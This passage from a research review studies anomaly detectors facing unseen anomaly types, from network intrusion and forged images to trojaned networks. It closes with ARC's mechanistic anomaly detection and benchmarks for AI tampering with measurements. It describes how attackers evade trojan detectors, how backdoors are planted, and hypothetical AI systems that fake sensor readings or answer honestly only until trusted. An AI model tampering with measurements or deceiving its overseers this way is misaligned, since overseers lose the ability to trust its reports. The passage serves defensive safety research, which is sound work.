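But boots and sandals are footwear, like sneakers, so this improvement seems to come from their similarity to sneakers rather than from variety in general. Trousers don't closely resemble shirts or sneakers, and Deep SAD's recall on them stayed at 5% when sneakers were added, compared with 32% without any known anomalies. The supervised autoencoder's recall on trousers rose from 7% with shirts alone to 22% with both types, still far below the normal-only autoencoder's 59%.

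Lack of variety isn't enough to cause harm, either. Sneakers are a single type, as shirts are, but training on them didn't change Deep SAD's recall on most types of dissimilar clothing. The hypersphere classifier did less well, and its recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%. In these experiments, the serious losses came when the known anomalies both lacked variety and were close to normal.

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers report results. Studies of outlier exposure usually give an average AUROC over several sources of anomalies, and that average can rise even when detection of some sources gets worse. For example, after training with a large, varied set of web images, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier improved slightly on average but got worse at detecting resized scenes, so even that much variety evidently doesn't prevent every loss.

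The classifiers in most outlier-exposure studies must also sort normal images into classes, which may stop them from discarding features that would help with unseen anomalies. Deep SAD has no such task, and its loss doesn't reward keeping the features that separate boots from tops. This can't be the whole explanation, because binary classifiers with no class labels also did well on natural photographs when they trained on web images.

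Variety therefore probably explains part of the difference, mainly because a more varied set is more likely to contain something like the next anomaly. A proper test would increase the number of kinds of known anomalies while keeping them equally close to normal data, and would report recall separately for each unseen type. The mixed set of shirts and sneakers changed both variety and closeness at once. For the nut factory, the worrying case is a set of ten very faint scratches, because these examples would most improve a detector of faint marks but would also be the most likely to disrupt its detection of everything else.

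### WSADBench and the three near and far settings

Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets in over 700,000 experiments. (They are not the group that developed BGAD or the group that proved the theorem on varied outliers.) Their benchmark, WSADBench, includes detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies, such as DevNet and Deep SAD, and general-purpose classifiers.

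It also includes tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to make predictions from tables of data and have no component designed for anomalies. Such a network takes the training table as part of its input, with labelled anomalies marked 1 and all other rows marked 0, and predicts the labels of new rows from these examples.

When the test anomalies were of known types, the specialised detectors did best only when very few anomalies were labelled. With 1% of anomalies labelled, DevNet had an average AUPR of 55.5% on tabular data, compared with 52.1% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. With all of them labelled, DevNet had 72.2% and CatBoost 88.3%. The foundation models overtook the specialised detectors with even fewer labels. With five labelled anomalies per dataset, the foundation model LimiX reached 64.1%, compared with 57.8% for PReNet, a specialised detector.

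For unseen types, the benchmark uses six datasets, which include carpets, metal nuts, medical images and the Mars pictures from Ding and colleagues' tests. Yao and colleagues measured how far each type of anomaly lies from the centre of the normal data, then divided the types into known and unseen in three ways:

- In Setting I, the known types are far from normal and the unseen types are near. At the plant, this would mean training on crushed nuts and testing on faint scars.
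- In Setting II, the known types are near and the unseen types are far, like training on faint scars and testing on crushed nuts.
- In Setting III, both the known and the unseen types are near.

In each setting, they gradually replaced known anomaly types in the test with unseen ones. In Setting I, the specialised detectors DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD led when all test anomalies were of known types, ahead of even the foundation models. As the share of unseen types grew, their AUPR dropped sharply, and at moderate shares they fell behind both the foundation models and the tree-based classifiers. The other two settings showed no such reversal because the specialised detectors were behind from the start.

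Some of the drop in Setting I would be likely with any detector, because near anomalies are harder to detect and the test contained more of them as the unseen share grew. The change in ranking is better evidence than the drop itself, since every detector faced the same harder test. Yao and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors memorise particular anomalies instead of learning patterns that generalise.

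The paper's example is the set of metal nuts in Setting I, with 10% of the known anomalies labelled. The whole dataset has 93 faulty nuts, so at most nine pictures were labelled. DevNet gave high scores to faults of the known types and scores near zero to other faults. GANomaly, which models normal data only, detected both groups but raised many false alarms. LimiX gave high scores to a compact region that included both groups.

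DevNet did much better on unseen faults in metal nuts in the BGAD comparison than in the new test. The two findings may be compatible, since the BGAD comparison averaged over the choice of known type, while the new test deliberately pairs far known faults with near unseen ones. AUROC can also remain high when unseen faults score near zero, provided good nuts score even lower. Still, the findings suggest very different things about how safe it would be to install DevNet in a factory.

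WSADBench doesn't directly measure whether training on known anomalies does harm, because a detector can perform worse than LimiX and still do better than it would have without labels. The benchmark does support Ye and colleagues' finding that training on far anomalies does little to help a detector find near ones. Deep SAD's recall on shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses changed by no more than two points after training on sneakers, and Setting I has the same arrangement of known and unseen types.

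The foundation models lost less performance as unseen types increased, and they remained competitive even when nearly all the test anomalies were unseen. Yao and colleagues think that pretraining helps these models generalise and that combining many trees helps CatBoost do so, but they didn't test either explanation. Detectors that model only normal data were even more stable, but they usually did no better than simple methods that use no labels. The exception was Setting II, where GANomaly improved as the unseen share grew, because far anomalies are easy to tell from normal data.

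Some examples labelled as anomalies are actually normal, and these can also mislead a detector. In tests on tabular data, Yao and colleagues found that labelling normal examples as anomalies generally did more damage than labelling anomalies as normal. Software that finds and removes examples with doubtful labels didn't reliably help. When normal examples were labelled as anomalies, it raised the AUPR of a classifier called TabM by 8.2 points but lowered that of the foundation model TabPFN by 3.2, perhaps because it also removed difficult examples that were correctly labelled.

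### Choosing a model with known anomalies

Known anomalies can influence a detector even if it isn't trained on them. Engineers usually save several versions of a network as it trains and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If the only faults in that set are scratches, they will keep the version that finds scratches best.

*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in graphs, where the anomalies are nodes such as fraudulent accounts. Each detector trained on normal nodes and 50 anomalies from one class, and the validation set had 30 more anomalies from the same class. In graphs with several classes of anomaly, the test also included the other classes. The researchers compared two published detectors, DEMO and NSReg, with their own, OUTPOST. They recorded 40 predictions before running the experiments to test them, and 12 were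 wrong.

They scored every run in two ways. The first uses the result from whichever pass through the training data did best on the test set. This is impossible when a detector is in actual use, but to their knowledge it is how earlier papers produced their figures. The second uses the result from the pass that did best on the validation set.

The choice of rule changed which detector scored highest on two of the seven graphs where all three could run. On a graph of computer products, OUTPOST scored 85.1% AUROC to NSReg's 83.7% under the first rule, but 77.1% to NSReg's 78.5% under the second. On a graph of photography products, DEMO scored highest under the first rule and NSReg under the second, but the differences there were small compared with the variation between runs.

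Choosing the version of OUTPOST on the test set, rather than with known anomalies, changed its scores more than its rank among the detectors. On the three small graphs where the "anomalies" were really uncommon product categories or research fields, its AUROC rose by 4.5 to 8.0 points, which is more than most differences between detectors. On the photography graph, the gain was 17.8 points when the test contained only unseen classes. The version chosen with known anomalies was therefore much worse than the best available one at detecting the unseen types.

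That gap overstates what better validation data could recover. Test scores go up and down during training, so the highest one is always partly luck. The same luck can make part of a detector look useful. Removing two components of OUTPOST lowered its best test score on the photography graph by 3.8 points. When validation data was used to choose the checkpoint, the loss was only 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant.

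On three graphs with real fraud, choosing on the test set added only 0.2 to 1.4 points. Hossain and colleagues link the size of the effect to whether the anomalies are real or relabelled. But each of those three graphs has only one class of anomaly, so the validation and test anomalies were of the same kind, which could also explain the small gain, at least partly. Unseen classes aren't the only factor either, because the gain was only about 2 points on two much larger graphs with relabelled anomalies and unseen classes.

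A technique can also help with relabelled classes and fail on real anomalies. OUTPOST uses pseudo-labelling, which treats its confident predictions on unlabelled nodes as correct labels. Removing this step lowered AUROC by 3.8 to 6.5 points on the three small graphs, but raised it by 0.6 and 1.0 points on two of the fraud graphs and made no significant difference on the third. Hossain and colleagues think this is because members of a relabelled class resemble one another, so confident predictions about them are mostly right. Fraudulent accounts may have less in common, and training on wrong predictions reinforces the mistakes.

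In its video tests, WSADBench always uses the model from the last training pass rather than choosing among passes. Under this rule, AR-Net, one of the oldest methods compared, came first with every combination of settings, ahead of newer and more complicated methods. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier papers reporting results from whichever pass did best on the test set, which favours methods whose results fluctuate between passes.

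A plant with several known types of fault would do better to keep one type out of training and use it for validation. Engineers could train on scratches and dents, choose the version of the detector that best detects discoloured nuts, and then repeat the process with a different type held out. This would at least favour a detector that finds faults it wasn't trained on, although the best version for discoloured nuts might not be the best for bad threads. Engineers with only ten pictures of scratches can't do this. It would be better for them to fix the length of training in advance than to use performance on scratches to decide when to stop.

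## What happens when attackers invent new kinds of attack

A worn tool cuts bad threads whether or not the factory's camera can detect them, but someone trying to sell faulty nuts could find out what the camera catches and produce a fault it misses. Detection rates measured on accidental anomalies may therefore overestimate how well a detector catches deliberate ones. Researchers have tested detectors on attacks absent from training in three fields: network intrusion, forged images, and neural networks with hidden malicious behaviour.

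### Old and new attacks on computer networks

Görnitz and colleagues point out that signature detection fails against new threats. Anomaly detection instead flags whatever departs from normal activity. DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, sponsored large tests of both methods in 1998 and 1999.

Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the 1998 test. They built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software playing the part of hundreds of users. Six research groups received seven weeks of recordings with the attacks labelled, then two weeks without labels. Some attack types occurred only in the second set. The attacks fell into four categories:

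- Probes scan a network for weaknesses.
- Denial-of-service attacks overload or crash a computer.
- Remote-to-local attacks let an outsider into a computer on which they have no account.
- User-to-root attacks give an ordinary user full control of a computer.

When limited to ten false alarms a day, the two best systems for each category of attack detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks on average, depending on the category. They did about as well on new probes and new user-to-root attacks, but detected fewer than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. The limit was strict, since the network had about 66,000 normal sessions a day and ten false alarms is a false positive rate of about 0.015%. The 5% rate in Ye and colleagues' experiments would have meant 3,300 false alarms a day.

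The new attacks that the systems caught resembled old ones. New probes used the same protocols and services as old probes, and usually contacted many addresses in a short time. New user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses, but many still opened a command window with full privileges, which the systems had learned to recognise. New remote-to-local attacks used different services and mechanisms, and the systems missed nearly all of them.

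Some of the missed attacks were obvious. One sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within a few seconds, and the three best general systems labelled it as normal traffic. Small changes to a known attack could also hide it from particular systems. Most of them missed a variant of an old attack that differed only in the size of the files it downloaded.

One group trained neural networks on normal sequences of events in the logs of a computer running Solaris, a version of Unix. Their anomaly detector caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on that computer, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten rules caught 77% and 91% of them using the same logs, with less than one false alarm a day. This is promising for anomaly detection, but the better rule-based system missed only two attacks, and the comparison doesn't separate old attacks from new ones.

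### The 1999 evaluation and its flaws

The organisers of the 1999 DARPA intrusion detection evaluation designed it mainly to measure performance on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, report on 18 systems and 58 types of attack. At no more than ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected an average of 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. All the systems completely missed the same ten types.

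The 19% may be slightly generous, because a few of the "new" attack types had already appeared in the training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* describes three weeks of training data. Two contained no attacks, so that groups could train anomaly detectors on them, and the other included several of the new attacks along with old ones.

Some attacks left no evidence in the data that a system examined. For example, many systems missed one attack because they didn't monitor the protocol it used. In other cases the evidence was available but no rule covered it. The 1999 test was the first to include Windows NT, and the groups had little experience with its logs. A later analysis found that those logs contained enough evidence to detect all but two of the Windows NT attacks with very few false alarms, but only by using a signature written for each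 attack.

The organisers also disguised some user-to-root attacks to hide their usual signs in network traffic. Systems that relied on this traffic had much more trouble detecting the disguised attacks, but systems that read the Solaris computer's own logs still detected them accurately because the logs contained the evidence.

The test data had serious limitations. Software generated the traffic on a simple network to imitate one Air Force base in early 1998. There was little traffic and its mix barely changed, which probably made normal activity easier to learn than it would be elsewhere. Lippmann and colleagues caution that their false alarm rates may not apply to real networks. They argue that the misses depend less on such details, because whether a system missed an attack followed from what evidence the attack left and what the system examined. This argument is convincing where a system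 ignored the relevant protocol, but less so for the exact figure of 19%, which also depends on which attacks the organisers happened to invent.

The KDD Cup 99 data, prepared from the 1998 recordings for a data-mining contest, also include attack types that appear only in the test set. They contain the same artificial traffic, and scores on them depend heavily on how a study counts attacks. On one day of the 1998 training data, a single flooding attack accounted for most of about 528,000 packets of one type. In the DARPA evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues counted each attack once, however many packets it contained. If a study counted every record separately, the score would depend mostly on floods, and a detector could score very well while missing every new way of breaking into an account.

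The choice of known attacks made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' radio tests, but later work suggests that the detector's design also matters. Görnitz and colleagues report that SSAD, their extension of a one-class method, stayed accurate on disguised network attacks that made competing methods less accurate.

### Forged images from unfamiliar generators

*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and Owens, 2019) tested whether a detector trained on fake images from one generator could recognise fakes from others. The researchers collected images from 11 generators, including systems for inventing faces, swapping faces and sharpening blurred pictures. All used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images with small filters. The researchers trained an ordinary image classifier on real photographs and fakes from ProGAN alone. It detected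 fakes from the other generators surprisingly well, including those from StyleGAN2, which had just appeared.

Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, a reproducibility study, identify two techniques meant to help the detector generalise: augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of each image, and a diverse dataset. All the training fakes came from ProGAN, so the dataset was diverse in what the pictures showed, not in how they were generated.

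Outlier exposure usually relies on many kinds of outlier, but here one kind of forgery was enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that CNN generators share systematic flaws. If so, a detector could learn those flaws from any one generator.

In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors of forged faces on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar datasets and images that had been processed further. They concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for practical use. Wang and colleagues' more optimistic result can also be right, because it depended on careful processing and augmentation. Pictures that circulate online have often been resized or compressed, which can weaken faint traces even if nobody intends to hide them.

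Both studies concern CNN generators. Diffusion models, such as the Stable Diffusion generator in Ilyas and colleagues' driving study, build a picture by removing noise in many steps. A detector that succeeds on ProGAN's relatives may not find the same flaws in pictures from diffusion models. A forger could therefore escape the detector by switching to a newer generator, without knowing how the detector works. Developers of generators also have a commercial reason to remove systematic flaws, because these make pictures look less real.

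### A detector trained on planted trojans

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a neural network. The network works normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a traffic sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

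Xu and colleagues detect trojans with a meta-classifier, which is a classifier whose inputs are other networks. They plant thousands of trojans themselves in order to train it, in the hope that it will also recognise trojans of other kinds. Of the three fields, this is the closest to what AI developers would do if they trained a detector on staged examples of tampering or deception. The method has four steps:

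1. Train 2,048 clean networks on a small set of clean data, each from a different random starting point.
2. Draw 2,048 random trojans and train a network with each one. Each draw sets the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the wrong label it should produce, and the share of training examples that contain it.
3. Give every network the same ten inputs and join its outputs into one list. For a network with ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
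4. Train a small classifier to tell clean networks from trojaned ones by these lists. Adjust the ten inputs at the same time, so that the outputs reveal as much as possible.

The trigger changes an input x into

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

where t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. The mask m is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the trigger's pattern has a brightness of 1 at that point. An opaque patch, with α = 0, changes the pixel to 1. A faint overlay, with α = 0.9, changes it only to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

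The meta-classifier averaged an AUROC of 97.1% across nine combinations of dataset and attack, with triggers similar to those it was trained on. The datasets included images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. Xu and colleagues then tested it on trojans that their random draws could not produce. The table compares it with a version trained only on clean networks.

| Trojans in the test | Digits, trojans in training | Digits, clean networks only | CIFAR-10, trojans in training | CIFAR-10, clean networks only |
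|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches, as in training | 99.8% | 61.6% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| Trigger changes each class to the next one | 100.0% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 70.4% |
| Attacker alters a network that is already trained | 100.0% | 50% or less | 98.9% | 50% or less |
| Trojan stays dormant until a user trains the network further | 99.1% | 98.8% | 92.8% | 50% or less |

Planted examples clearly helped here, including in detecting kinds of trojan that were not among them. None of these rows shows the harm that Ye and colleagues found with some known anomalies. But the version trained on clean networks was a weak baseline, and a better one-class method might have narrowed the gap, as happened with the metal nuts.

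The meta-classifier also detected triggers with new shapes, such as hearts and watermarks, with an AUROC of 96.7% to 99.9% on digits and 89.4% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues stress that these shapes cover many more pixels than the small patches used in training, but they are still smaller than the faint whole-input overlays that made up about a fifth of the training triggers.

Trojans were harder to detect in networks of an unfamiliar design. In an experiment with photographs of dogs and cats, Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on five network designs and tested it on a sixth. AUROC was between 81.3% and 89.8%, depending on which design they held out. These tests used trojans of the familiar kind and only 64 training networks per design, and they expect that more training networks would help.

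In every test, the trojan made a classifier give a wrong label when somebody added a pattern to its input, and the meta-classifier trained on networks that did the same task as the suspect ones, or nearly the same task. The tests mostly changed one aspect of the trojan at a time. None included a trigger that depends on the meaning of an input, or hidden behaviour other than choosing the wrong class.

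Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew the meta-classifier and its ten inputs could always evade it, with almost no loss in the trojan's effectiveness. They then chose part of the detector at random and kept it secret. Against attackers who practised on their own random copies, AUROC averaged 89.0% and ranged from 75.6% to 97.3%, compared with an average of 96.2% without such an attack. Secrecy therefore preserved much of the detector's performance, but only against this particular strategy.

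### Trojan-detection competitions

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organisers made trojans harder to detect by training the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier scored 63.4% AUROC on these networks, while the winning team scored 99.98%.

Other entrants competed to design trojans that existing detectors would miss. The organisers used one of the leading designs to make networks for a final round. The meta-classifier scored 49.8%, which is no better than guessing, but two teams scored 100%.

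The most successful new detectors examined the networks' weights instead of their outputs. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer and trained a basic model on them, which worked for three of the four image datasets. The attackers had apparently removed the trace from the outputs but not from the weights. Mazeika and colleagues think it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large trace in the weights.

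This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about unseen types. In the main detection round, teams trained their detectors on labelled networks that contained the same two kinds of trojan as the test networks. The defenders also moved last in the final round, so the attackers had no chance to study the perfect detectors and respond to them.

Other traces might also be common to many trojans. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) built a collection of more than 3,000 clean and trojaned networks and found that trojans change the shape of the boundaries between classes. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) looks for a single class whose last-layer weights stand out from those of the other classes, and reports 100% detection on commonly used datasets with six types of trigger.

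Whether a trojan leaves that kind of trace depends on the attacker's goal. A trojan that changes each class to the next has no single target class, so no class necessarily stands out. Xu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, which assumes a single target class, scored only 51.5% and 52.3% against such trojans on digits and CIFAR-10.

The longest series of competitions was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) find that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt to each new domain. Smaller changes mattered much less. In an image round from February 2021, differences in network design changed the best detectors' accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average.

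Detectors in the programme often overfitted to the networks supplied for training. Variety was hard to achieve because each network took hours to train. The settings for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different networks, but the organisers could analyse only about 300.

Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem. A trigger for such a model can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. They also report that analysing weights becomes much less effective in large, complex networks, where the trojan's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

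*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a much better result for a narrower problem. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a language model behaves. The paper's detector perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones on held-out benchmarks for three families of language model. It examines only the added weights, so the model's billions of other weights don't obscure traces of the backdoor. The paper leaves testing against further kinds of attack, and against attackers who adapt to the detector, for future work.

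### Which traces an attacker can remove

In all three fields, detectors built for old attacks also worked on new attacks when both left a common trace. The table lists the main traces and what happened to them.

| Field | Trace shared by old and new attacks | Whether an attacker could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Signs in network traffic that a user has gained full control | Yes, by disguising the session |
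| Network intrusion | Signs of the same attack in the computer's own logs | Not with the disguises in the 1999 test |
| Forged images | Flaws common to CNN generators | Possibly, by using a different kind of generator |
| Trojans | Unusual outputs on chosen inputs | Yes, by designing the trojan to evade existing detectors |
| Trojans | Unusual statistics in the weights | Not in the 2022 competition |

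The traces that lasted seem more closely tied to the attacker's goal. Someone who takes control of a computer has to run commands on it, so logs of those commands are harder to avoid than suspicious words in network traffic. A forger doesn't need a generator's flaws, so they can disappear without making the forgery any less useful. Trojans fall in between, because the attacker has to change a neural network's weights to make it respond to a trigger, but the change doesn't have to be statistically unusual and may be too small to notice in a large network.

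Training on known attacks doesn't show a detector which of their traces are necessary, so it may rely on accidental features that an attacker can drop without weakening the attack. More varied training attacks can help, but not if they all share the same accidental feature. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, every planted trojan responded to a pattern that somebody had added to the input. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well detection would work on a network that misbehaves without such a pattern. The same doubt applies to deception probes trained on staged lies.

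## Detecting tampering without examples of tampering

Xu and colleagues could train a classifier on trojans because they had planted the trojans themselves and knew which networks contained one. A developer who wants to detect an AI system tampering with measurements may have no labelled cases at all. Paul Christiano illustrates this problem with a diamond in a vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows even when people can't trust its outputs.

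Cameras film the diamond, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. An owner who uses these predictions to choose a security plan may pick one that keeps a diamond on camera without protecting the real one.

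### Why labelled tampering is missing

An ordinary classifier would need labelled examples of both real and faked safety. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect that nobody will have these examples. The labels would have to come from another measurement, such as a person's judgement of the footage, and the tampering may fool that too. People may also find it too hard to fake every measurement themselves while knowing for certain what happened.

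People can stage crude tampering, for example by taping a photograph over a lens. But a capable AI system might tamper in a way that nobody has thought of, which would be an unseen type of anomaly.

Trusted examples are easier to get than examples of tampering. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI system that first learns to imitate human demonstrations and later learns by trial and error to get higher rewards. People understand the demonstrations well enough to rule out tampering, so these form a trusted set. People may no longer be able to follow what the system does after the later training, so examples produced after that are untrusted.

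### Checking whether the usual reason applies

ARC proposes learning the usual reason why the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether it applies to each new prediction. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears because light reflects off a stable object. If a thief swaps it for a perfect-looking fake between two video frames, the pictures don't change, but the usual reason no longer applies.

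This is called mechanistic anomaly detection because the anomaly is in how the model reaches its output. The detector should flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles unusually, but not an unusual input that it handles in the usual way. Let f(x) be some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the usual reasons.

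ARC hopes the same method could catch a model that answers honestly in training only because it expects honesty to help it survive, and then gives false answers once people rely on it. The model would use the same knowledge of the world in both situations, but its reason for giving an answer would change.

A few cases of tampering might slip into the trusted set. ARC therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases could be the full set of good ones. The detector raises an alarm if even one such set fails to explain the new case.

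Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of trusted cases because nobody came near it, in 9.5% because a guard was present, and in 0.5% because the video froze. With ε at 1%, a frozen video raises an alarm because the other two reasons cover 99.5% of trusted cases, which is above the 99% threshold. A guard doesn't raise one, because the reasons other than the guard cover only 90.5%. The rule would also raise an alarm if the diamond really was safe, but for a reason as rare as the frozen video.

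A bigger problem is that the diamond may appear safe for a legitimate reason that never occurred in the trusted set. If nobody tried to rob the vault in those examples, a new lock that stops a thief is also unusual, and the detector may flag it as readily as a tampered camera.

ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the lock works, the diamond's presence alone explains both the picture and the plate's reading, just as it did in the trusted cases. A thief has to fake the picture and the reading separately, so they agree for a different reason. ARC considers this plausible but set it aside until it had a precise definition of an explanation, which it lacked in 2022. Experiments since then have mostly used simpler substitutes, such as statistics of a network's internal activations.

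### The choice between trusted examples and staged tampering

The alternative is to stage tampering and train a classifier on it, so that the detector learns directly which differences matter. If the training data also include unfamiliar but harmless changes, the detector can learn to accept a new lock and reject a covered camera lens. ARC expects such a classifier to work on toy versions of the vault problem.

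Training a detector only on trusted examples requires no assumptions about what form tampering will take. A classifier trained on examples of covered camera lenses may learn to recognise tape, and would then miss a hacked video feed. A detector that flags unusual reasons could catch both. But it could also raise many false alarms about harmless novelty, since much of the value of a capable AI system would come from solutions people hadn't thought of.

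### A benchmark for measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test detection without labelled tampering. Each case has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the detector doesn't get in training. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the true answer. The untrusted set includes cases where every measurement is positive. These are real positives if the true answer is also positive, and fake positives if it is negative. AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

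| Dataset | True answer to find | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a list in a short program still contains a "Diamond" object | Three printed checks of the list |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really reach its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks of the bank account |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version contains three features that the condition would add |
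| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Results of test cases |

In one fake positive from the diamond data, a program adds a rock as hard as a diamond and changes how the vault reports its shine and contents. Another piece of code then removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass.

The diamond data have 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones for training. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% fail every check and 15% pass only some. The training data therefore contain tampering, but nobody has marked which positives are fake.

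Most of the detection methods start from a measurement predictor, a language model that the researchers trained on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all are positive. They compared seven methods:

- Trusted fine-tuning trains a new copy of the language model on trusted examples only. The measurements and the truth are identical there, so the model might learn to predict either.
- Predictor confidence uses the measurement predictor as it is, in the hope that it gives real positives higher scores than fake ones.
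- A trusted probe is a small classifier that reads the measurement predictor's activations and trains on trusted examples, while the predictor stays fixed.
- An evidence-of-tampering probe learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and successful attempts may produce similar activations.
- A dirtiness probe learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look the least like trusted ones.
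- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that separates cases with all measurements positive from the rest, then trains a probe on trusted examples. The probe can't use that direction, so it has to find another sign of the truth.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model on individual measurements everywhere, but leaves untrusted positives out when it trains the prediction that all are positive. The model therefore never learns to make that prediction from signs of successful tampering. (One sentence in the paper describes leaving out untrusted negatives, but the formula and appendix leave out the positives.)

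On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines. With a small code model, AUROC was 93% for the evidence-of-tampering probe, 91% for the dirtiness probe and 89% for exclusion fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true answers to find a ceiling. They write in their discussion that some methods almost match this ceiling, but in their detailed results they write that none comes close.

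The evidence-of-tampering probe also performed best on the stories and text properties, but scored well below the ceiling on both. Some probes trained on trusted stories did worse than guessing, because a feature that indicated the truth in those stories indicated the opposite in the others. On function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines.

They also set a threshold on the diamond data without labelled tampering. They modelled the scores of all positives as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for fakes and one for real positives, and chose a threshold that should let through 5% of fakes. The two best probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The method depends on having many unlabelled fakes whose scores form a single cluster.

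The diamond data included a form of test on held-out types. Each version left a quarter of the more complicated code actions out of training, and detection was about as good on programs that used only those actions. This is encouraging, but the same researchers wrote all the actions for the same small program, and no AI system was trying to evade the detectors.

### The assumptions that replace tampered examples

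The evidence-of-tampering probe relies on the assumption that failed tampering leaves traces. For example, an AI system that hacks only one of two cameras leaves two conflicting pictures. The approach works only if the system sometimes fails and its failed tampering resembles its successful tampering inside the network.

Exclusion fine-tuning draws on ARC's idea that measurements agree for one reason when the diamond is safe and for another when somebody has faked them. The method requires the measurement predictor to infer whether the diamond is there and use that result to predict each measurement. If it predicts each measurement separately, there is no shared reason for the detector to find.

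The datasets partly support the assumption about failures. In the stories, conflicting measurements are strong evidence of tampering, and the probe that uses them did best. In function correctness, conflicts are weak evidence because a program may fail some tests through an innocent mistake, and the probe didn't help. But it did help with text properties, where conflicts are also weak evidence. Function correctness was so difficult that even detectors trained on the true answers did badly, so it is a poor test of the assumption.

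Even if failures leave traces, the traces may not show who was tampering. Signs of attempted tampering could appear both when an AI system protects the cameras from a thief and when it lets the thief succeed. A detector that flags such signs would discourage the system from defending the vault.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, Bob's rule places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, so it is right about Tokyo and wrong about Sydney.

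They made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions. The detector trained only on Alice's easiest questions, then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It worked in three steps:

1. Train a probe on each layer of the network to predict the answer.
2. Collect the outputs of all the probes for each trusted question into a list x, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists.
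3. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This distance is large when the outputs of layers that normally agree differ. Suppose two layers' outputs each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both are 1 above their means, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, it is about 4.5. Such a disagreement could happen with Bob, because probes on middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answer.

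The best versions averaged an AUROC of 95% and were nearly perfect on most sets of questions. Results were weakest on sets where the models had learned little difference between Alice and Bob.

However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. EleutherAI, a research group that includes some of the same researchers, later replaced the two names with varied sets of names and used different Alice-like names in training and testing. This made detection harder on some sets of questions.

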